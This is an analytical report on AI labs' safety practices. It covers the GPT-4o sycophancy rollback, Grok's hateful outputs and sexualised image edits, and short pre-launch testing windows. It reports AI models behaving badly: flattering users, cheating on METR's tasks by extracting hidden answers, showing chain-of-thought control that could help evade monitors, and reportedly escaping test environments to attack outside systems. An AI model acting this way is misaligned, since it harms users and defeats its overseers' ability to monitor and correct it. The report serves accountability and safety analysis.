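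OpenAI wrote openly that it had considered whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because users had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. Neither account mentions a rival's launch forcing the date. OpenAI had the testers' warning before the release and chose to trust the test results and user response instead, so a longer testing window might not have changed the decision.

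### Four days in April

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the fault and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its long explanation |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. Changing it is much quicker than replacing a model, but it changes only the model's instructions, not what the model learned in training. OpenAI used the prompt to reduce the damage while it restored the older version. By its own dates, OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the fault, a few hours to make the first fix and roughly two days to complete the full one, which is fast for a product of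 that size.

It is less clear that OpenAI's monitoring deserves the credit. OpenAI says it watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the weekend. But users had complained in public straight away, and the company would have had difficulty missing their complaints. VentureBeat reported that one of these users was Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive.

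The rollback also undid less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told the public that it had "more balanced" behaviour. GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version. OpenAI did not mention in its long explanation that the restored version had a milder form of the same fault.

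There had been signs as early as March, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH can't have caused all of these, since it was fully live for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But if the March emails count as detection, OpenAI's three days become more than three weeks, and the April rollback fixed only the part of the problem that people were mocking online.

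### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He preferred OpenAI's longer second post, which he compared to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. OpenAI made many promises across the two posts.

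| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Let users choose between several personalities | OpenAI had done this by November 2025 |
| Steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy | GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Work had begun before the incident, and OpenAI concluded that it had to speed up |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Outsiders can't see the weights, and an October 2025 memo set a target for daily users |
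| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Outsiders would know only if OpenAI disclosed a launch that it had blocked |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test "in some cases" | The wording is too loose to check |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Easy to check for announced updates and very hard for unannounced ones |

There is some outside evidence that the model improved. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it significantly better in simulated crises. OpenAI also began looking for distress among users and estimated that 0.07% of them, or about 560,000 people,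 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It deserves credit for collecting and publishing that figure.

The promise to block launches would reveal the most about OpenAI's safety culture, but it is among the hardest to confirm. OpenAI's actions in the following months suggest that the pressure behind the April decision remained. When it launched GPT-5, it abruptly removed the older models, and some users protested losing something they were attached to. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI then changed its plans and kept GPT-4o available. This was also a rollback, but it brought back the more flattering model. There was a decent argument for it, since taking away a companion overnight can hurt people. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026 despite renewed protests, with 0.1% of users still using it daily, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

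In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal is worrying because an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, had found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. Lonely people may simply chat more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. But OpenAI had already gone wrong once that year by relying on the number of people who came back every day.

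### Grok's altered instructions

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. It replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so its failures are visible immediately.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next night, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, Gizmodo reported. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not identify the person who made it. The company restored the old prompt within about two days of the change.

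Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists xAI's promises to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had reason to act, because whoever made the unauthorised change had got round its existing review. The Decoder noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when it said a former OpenAI employee was responsible.

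Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed bad responses the next morning, and xAI disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update, which would be around 3 p.m. xAI contained the fault within hours of noticing it, faster than OpenAI had in April, but switching off a chatbot's replies is easier than replacing the model behind a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

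Musk at first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. The apology xAI posted late that Friday was far more useful. In it, the company explained that the update had brought back old instructions, and that staff had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Other lines were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging", so Grok matched the tone of hateful posts. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

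This explanation is a good sign, because it would help another company avoid the same mistake. The failure also resembles ChatGPT's, since in both cases an attempt to please users overrode something more important. But the explanation fits badly with xAI's promises in May. A team that watches Grok day and night should have noticed the 11 p.m. change before morning, unless the offensive posts didn't begin until then. Even xAI's first statement, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported, credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. Publishing the prompts probably couldn't have prevented the failure either, because the harmful lines came from separate code.

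### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, X added tools that let people edit images with Grok directly on the site. A stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post and ask Grok to "put her in a bikini", and the result would appear publicly. Most of the targets were women and girls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

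People had used Grok to remove women's clothes in pictures since at least May 2025. Musk knew of the trend by 2 January, when he joked about a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. DW reported that on 14 January X announced it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

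Even this restriction did not fully contain the fault, and TechSpot (2026) noted reports that it was simple to bypass. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired journalists found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's own website. In a filing before its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

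X blames people who deliberately broke its rules. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement in which the company said that bad actors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had "acted promptly". xAI had already sued a man in July for using Grok to make such images (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). But a user who types a plain request and gets the picture hasn't circumvented anything, though people who make these images do deserve much of the blame and any popular image editor will attract them. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month by the end of that year.

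This is the only one of the three Grok incidents to have produced a long list of legal proceedings, and most were still open in late 2026:

- **Britain.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. It decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no provisional finding by 14 October. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
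- **European Union.** The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January. One issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's features, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact on risk. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The case was unresolved on 3 December.
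- **United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November for allegedly misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. No court has ruled on the allegations.
- **Private claims.** Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported in July.

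Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking the chatbot in January. All three had restored access by 1 February, with Malaysia and the Philippines doing so after X or xAI promised or announced changes.

### What a quick rollback is worth

| Incident | From recognition to containment | Cause the company gave | What it published |
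|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hours for a first fix, about two days in full | Its own training and launch decision | A detailed post-mortem |
| Grok, May 2025 | Under two days | An unauthorised change | A short statement and its system prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Hours | Old instructions that an update brought back | A detailed statement and the new prompt |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | At least 12 days, and incomplete | Users who broke the rules | Short statements |

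Some people admire a fast, candid rollback, while others see it as proof of carelessness. Each group is considering only part of what happened. The company noticed a fault, gave something up and accepted embarrassment, as a careful company would. But its release checks had missed the fault, which should happen less often at a careful company.

Likelihood ratios can put the two halves together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious fault gets past a careful lab's checks in 10% of years and past a careless lab's checks in 30%. After that, the chances of a quick rollback are 0.6 for the careful lab and 0.3 for the careless one, as in the earlier example. An observer who starts at 50% that a lab is careful could then see one of these things:

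- **A fault and a quick rollback.** The probabilities are 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09. The ratio is 0.67, and the observer drops to 40%.
- **A fault and no quick rollback.** The probabilities are 0.04 and 0.21. The ratio is 0.19, and the observer drops to 16%.
- **No rollback, and no information about faults.** The probabilities are 0.94 and 0.91. The ratio is 1.03, and the observer rises to 51%.

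On these numbers, a rollback should improve your opinion of a company only if you already knew about the fault. Otherwise, learning of the fault should lower your opinion more than the rollback raises it. A year without rollbacks is almost no evidence of care, because it is nearly as likely at a careless lab, which may have had no serious fault or may have left one in place. OpenAI rolled nothing back over users' distress in March 2025 because it wasn't looking for distress, and X's risk reports didn't cover Grok because X hadn't assessed it. A simple count of rollbacks would also be unfair to companies that release often, since one that updates its chatbot every month has more chances to fail than one that does so twice a year.

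### Old faults and new ones

A fault that nobody had seen before is weak evidence of a company's priorities, since no list of tests is complete. A second fault of the same kind is much harder to excuse if the company had already recognised the first and promised to fix its cause, though it is difficult to decide which faults count as the same kind.

Judged by which safeguard failed, Grok's failures in February, May and July 2025 look like one fault that came back twice. Each time, a change to Grok's instructions reached the public before anyone had caught its effects. The results look unrelated, since Grok censored certain sources in February, talked about South Africa in May and praised Hitler in July. xAI could reasonably blame a single employee in February. By May, the fault lay in a review process that still let one person make such a change, and in July a change got through without any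 rogue employee. The image scandal involved a different safeguard, but the fault wasn't new, because the first cases had surfaced seven months earlier.

OpenAI's record is better but imperfect. Sycophancy was a known risk when it launched HH, and Altman said the previous update had also been sycophantic. But after the rollback, the next major model was less sycophantic, and outside researchers confirmed part of the improvement.

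It also matters whether the company had anything to lose by fixing the fault. Nobody at xAI stood to gain from "MechaHitler", and xAI switched off Grok's replies within hours. The image tools, however, were popular. Musk praised a jump in X's user numbers while pictures of digitally undressed people were spreading, and Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". The images were a harder problem, because xAI could not solve it by restoring an earlier prompt and had to work out which edits to allow. But X could have switched off image editing in the meantime, as xAI had done with Grok's replies in July, and instead it began by restricting image editing in replies to paying users.

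## How long are models tested before launch, and does competition shorten it?

Labs rarely publish their testing windows (the time testers have with a near-final model before launch). Most known figures come from passing remarks in system cards, reports by outside testers, and employees who spoke anonymously to newspapers.

A few outside testers appear repeatedly in these records. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, and SecureBio tests what they know about dangerous biology. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so it may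 contain a stray error, but most entries quote a system card or a METR report.

| Model and launch | Company's figure | Outside tester's figure | Anonymous testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Over six months of safety work | | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers had versions from early March | | One week for tests of catastrophic risk |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | | METR: 12 and 6 days | |
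| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | | METR: about a week | |
| o3, April 2025 | METR: 15 days | METR: three weeks | Days, for some testers |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | | METR: three weeks | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI: access 7 days before launch | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | | METR: two weeks | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI: 8 days; CAISI: a week | | |
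| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: a week | | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | | |

The table does not show a steady decline. GPT-4's six months is much longer than any later figure, but it covers all of OpenAI's safety work after training, while most of the other figures cover one outside group's access. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was about a week on two occasions, then three working days. Many launches are missing from the table, and a company has more reason to publish a long testing window than a short one.

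### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o's one week of testing is the best-documented case of a short testing period, because someone defending OpenAI confirmed it. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported (in an article also carried by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush their tests to meet it. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was the framework's first big trial. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before this testing began. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

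A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the internal group that reviews the results that it would have little time.

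OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and promised to allow more time in future.

The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. OpenAI could fix the date and still choose which model to launch based on the tests, and very few companies under deadline pressure have described anything as sensible. But the plan depended on the tests catching the problem within the week, and on the reviewers having time to understand what the testers had found. Rehearsals save time on setting up tests, but they don't help much when someone needs three days to explain a strange result. The representative said the team's conclusion afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

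OpenAI's system card seems to contradict the one-week figure, since it dates the start of outside red-teaming to early March, about ten weeks before launch. But those red-teamers had successive snapshots of the model, some from well before it was finished. Testing early snapshots can reveal many faults, though not those that first appear in the last round of training.

### Days for o3

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was now giving some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, they sometimes had less than a week, and a current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

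METR had between two and three weeks with o3, so "days" was not true of every tester, though it may have been true of those who talked to the newspaper. OpenAI had also shown o3 publicly in December 2024, nearly four months before launch, when it invited safety researchers to apply to *Early access for safety testing*, a programme for its next frontier models. But the o3 it released in April differed from the one it had shown in December, so tests on the December model only partly count as tests of the released one.

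The newspaper also made two complaints that have little to do with the number of days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises them:

- OpenAI had committed itself to testing specially trained versions of its models. A tester takes the model, trains it further on, say, virology, and sees how much a determined expert could get out of it. This needs custom data and outside specialists. OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, weaker models.
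- Testers often got a checkpoint, a version saved during development, instead of the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said automation had made the tests more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain the shorter tests, but not why OpenAI had run a promised test only on older models.

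### What a tester can do in a week

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares testing windows with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The paper argues that testers given one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and try known tricks, but will often find only the obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or repeat a run that failed.

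Among the outside testers named in the table, only METR may have had access for as long as the European figure. It received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but neither METR nor OpenAI has said publicly whether METR kept access until then. METR's evaluation took three weeks.

The pre-launch testing of Claude Opus 4.6 fits Charnock and colleagues' account. Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model without one on 5 February and, to its credit, reported this in its system card.

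Longer testing windows have a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version testers evaluate is not the one that ships. A company could avoid this by freezing the model, but then it couldn't fix problems during testing.

UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past a model's refusals on a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI changed its safeguards and said that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration before launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). So however early UK AISI received the model, it had almost no time to test the safeguards that were released. SecureBio finished its eight days of tests on two pre-release versions two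 weeks before OpenAI published the system card.

### What the system cards leave out

System cards have become very long, but they are still poor sources for this question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners sent feedback. Readers could better judge how thorough the testing was if they also knew how long the partners had the model and whether any of them were trying to break it.

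The lack of a start date for testing matters more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the running notes a model makes before it answers. UK AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have shown more directly whether the model gets past monitors in practice. It said its analysis as a whole lacked depth because of "a limited amount of testing time". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes these caveats but no start date, so an outsider can't tell whether testing lasted four days or four weeks.

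OpenAI has been more open about what testers receive. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gives some testers models with fewer safeguards and direct access to the chain of thought. OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Payment never depends on the result, and METR accepts no payment.

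When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had most of the access a tester could want, including the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards. It still couldn't reliably measure how long a task the model could complete, because the model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer. METR's estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the cheating. METR (2026) added that no ordinary pre-release test could establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because this requires deep access to internal systems, so two more weeks of testing would not have settled that question. METR's post doesn't give the dates of its access. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, although METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

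Sometimes a tester gets no access to a model before launch. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, though it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that the decision caused concern within the British government. Time pressure is a poor explanation, since the American organisations had time to test. Politics may be a better one, because the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's previous models in June.

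### Late cards and missing cards

Document lag is much easier to measure than the testing window, because the dates of the launch and the system card are both public.

| Product | Launch | System card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
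| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

OpenAI first released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the product's system card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. Waiting for the wider release is defensible, but the first subscribers had already been using the product for three weeks.

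Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release and that its documentation would come with general availability. Google published the model card before then, but it had opened the model to free users within days of launch. The "experimental" label was therefore a better guide to the state of the documentation than to the number of people who could use the model. Google had also called Bard experimental.

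OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need a separate system card. That is reasonable if the model has no capabilities beyond those of an earlier, documented model, but readers have to take the company's word for it. xAI's case is the weakest. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company published no results until six weeks after the launch, and Grok had praised Hitler the day before it.

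A model card published after launch doesn't prove that the testing was late, since staff may finish the tests before launch and need another month to write up the results. But a company that writes the card after launch does so knowing the model is already out, and outsiders see it too late to object to the release.

OpenAI's launch-day cards in 2026 are a real improvement on this record, but they create a new problem because the first version may be wrong. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Anthropic also corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described a change to a test's grading that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the test. These errors are modest, and publishing a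 log of them is good practice, but they suggest that staff were finishing the documents in a hurry.

### Launches near a rival's

On 1 December 2025, three years after Google declared a "code red", Altman declared one at OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had just beaten GPT-5 on several benchmarks. According to an opinion article in UnHerd, Altman told staff to delay work on agents, advertising and other projects and focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the code red.

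Nobody trains and tests a large model in ten days. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had been in preparation for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. The memo can have changed only the end of the process, which is when most safety testing of a near-final model happens. Whether it did is impossible to say, because miclchen's list contains no testing window for GPT-5.2. (The memo also took people away from agents and advertising, so rivalry can delay products as well as hurry them.)

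The GPT-4o launch is better evidence. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, the day before the Google event at which AI Overviews appeared, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google. Because the date, the rival and the one-week test are all on record, this is about as close as the public evidence comes to showing that competition shortened a particular test, though the link to Google still rests on unnamed sources.

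Most other coincidences between launches are worth much less. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026, within minutes of each other. UK AISI had had three working days with the Anthropic model, and it is tempting to connect the two facts. But labs now release models so often that near misses are bound to happen. Suppose that two rivals each make 12 notable releases a year, on random dates. The chance that a third company's launch falls within two days of at least one of them is then about 28%:

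1 − (1 − 5/365)^24 ≈ 0.28

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. The model came out two days after Claude Fable 5.1, so someone who knew only the release dates might suspect that OpenAI had rushed.

OpenAI's written safety policy also allows for its standards to change in response to competitors. The company revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the day before it released o3. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the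 adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those are serious conditions, and it is better for a company to plan for this openly than quietly. But under this clause, another lab's weak safeguards can still lead OpenAI to lower its own standards.

### Warnings about the tests themselves

The most direct evidence comes from a New York Times report published on 29 September 2026 and reproduced in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the report, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. OpenAI's models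 later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious launch date. The employees had put a specific risk in writing, and the people in charge knew about it and cited the schedule in response. The Times had seen messages, so the story doesn't rest only on the memory of unhappy staff. OpenAI told The Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives may also have had technical reasons for thinking the existing monitoring was good enough, though it would then be odd that they cited the release date. Nobody has shown that the extra measures would have prevented the escape.

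The report gives reason to doubt that a longer testing window is always safer. People usually assume it is because they expect the danger to begin at launch, but if a model can do damage during a test, a long test without proper monitoring may be worse than a short one with it. After the escape, OpenAI required new models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely, so some testing now has to happen before wide internal use.

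There is also a dispute over who at OpenAI can ask for more time. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose representative had negotiated the fallback plan for GPT-4o. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

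The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest, since both describe separate senior people in charge of separate risks. Constantin objected that no single team now sees all the risks together, but OpenAI can fairly answer that Jain does. Testing plainly continued, because Astra's card, five weeks later, contains a long set of tests, and OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. Outsiders can't see whether the new arrangement makes it harder to change a launch date. In April 2024, one person saw that the schedule for the May tests would be tight and could raise this with the leadership as the whole team's problem. Three specialists who each need two more days may find it harder to make the same case, or Jain may make it for them more effectively than a separate team could.

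### Could testing simply have got faster?

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times, that automation saves time, is plausible. In 2023, experts typed many of the attacks on GPT-4 by hand. By 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker, called GPT-Red, and a stock of old jailbreaks to try on every new model. Reusing a test also takes less effort than inventing one. Rehearsing for GPT-4o let OpenAI move work out of the testing window without dropping any of it.

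Some releases also need less testing because they change less. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model does not go beyond what the company's existing models can do. Charnock and colleagues, who want testers to have more access overall, accept that basic access may be enough for a minor update. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it didn't repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting, which runs the same model with more computing power per question, because it considered the existing results a good enough guide. Skipping those tests is a legitimate way to save time if the extra computing power doesn't affect the risks, but repeating them would presumably have tested that.

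Automation can shorten only the work that software can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full test programme took 24 weeks in 2023. Running and scoring tests took 18 of them, and experts spent the other six trying out laboratory scenarios and debating odd results. If software now does the first part ten times faster, the programme takes 1.8 + 6 = 7.8 weeks. To get closer to one week, the company has to do the expert work on an earlier version, hire many more experts to work in parallel, or skip some of the expert work.

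Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a benchmark on which every new model scores nearly 100% can't show which model is more dangerous. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests of whether a model can help design new biological threats and introduced three others. It also dropped two older tests for prompt injection. Testers have to make further changes when models notice they are being tested. As a result, testers can reuse the fewest tests when a model is much stronger than the last one, which is also when they most need the time.

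Efficiency and haste would leave different traces, and some of them are already visible:

- **Unfinished work.** An efficient tester finishes early. A hurried one leaves tests out, as UK AISI did with Astra's agent tests and as Apollo did with its whole assessment of Opus 4.6. This is the clearest sign available today, and it points towards haste, at least for outside testers. A company's own staff may have had longer.
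- **Slow tests.** If automation is the explanation, the saved days should leave room for the work that resists it, such as training a model on virology to see what an expert could extract. The Financial Times' account of o3 points the other way. If such tests had returned for later models, OpenAI's case would be stronger.
- **Size of the change.** Big new models should get longer windows than small updates. METR's evaluations fit this, with three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model based on its successor.
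- **When the faults turn up.** If testers found their last serious fault in the first week of a four-week window, a shorter window might have done. If they were still finding new ones the day before launch, it was too short. This would need a dated list of findings, which the labs presumably keep and don't publish.
- **Rivals' launches.** Windows should not shrink in the weeks after a competitor's success. Checking this would take the date on which testing began for perhaps 20 or 30 launches, and miclchen's list gives an exact one for only seven.
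- **The fallback.** A company that means to obey its tests decides beforehand what it will launch if they go badly. OpenAI had such a plan for GPT-4o, which is the best evidence that its squeezed week was more than a formality. It would be stronger evidence still if OpenAI had ever had to use one.

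## What do delayed and cancelled releases show?

OpenAI never needed its fallback plan for GPT-4o, but it and Anthropic have postponed, restricted or withheld several other models since July 2025. A delay can be evidence about safety culture because a company gives something up by waiting, but how much it gives up varies widely, and in one case the White House had asked the company to wait.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave | What happened next |
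|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Postponed it in July 2025, days before launch | More tests in "high-risk areas" | Release on 5 August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited it to selected organisations, April 2026 | Hacking ability | A safer version for the public in June |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Postponed it in June 2026 | A request from the White House | Release on 9 July |
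| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Slowed its development in August 2026 | Possibly "critical" hacking ability | Release on 3 September, with full hacking abilities for selected partners only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Withheld it on 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | A later version, GPT-6.2, by mid-November |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Paused general release, as it disclosed on 30 November 2026 | Weak filters against misuse | Pause to last until the filters improve |
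| Anthropic's next model | Put off training by at least six weeks, announced the same day | Security and alignment | Training due to start in January 2027 |

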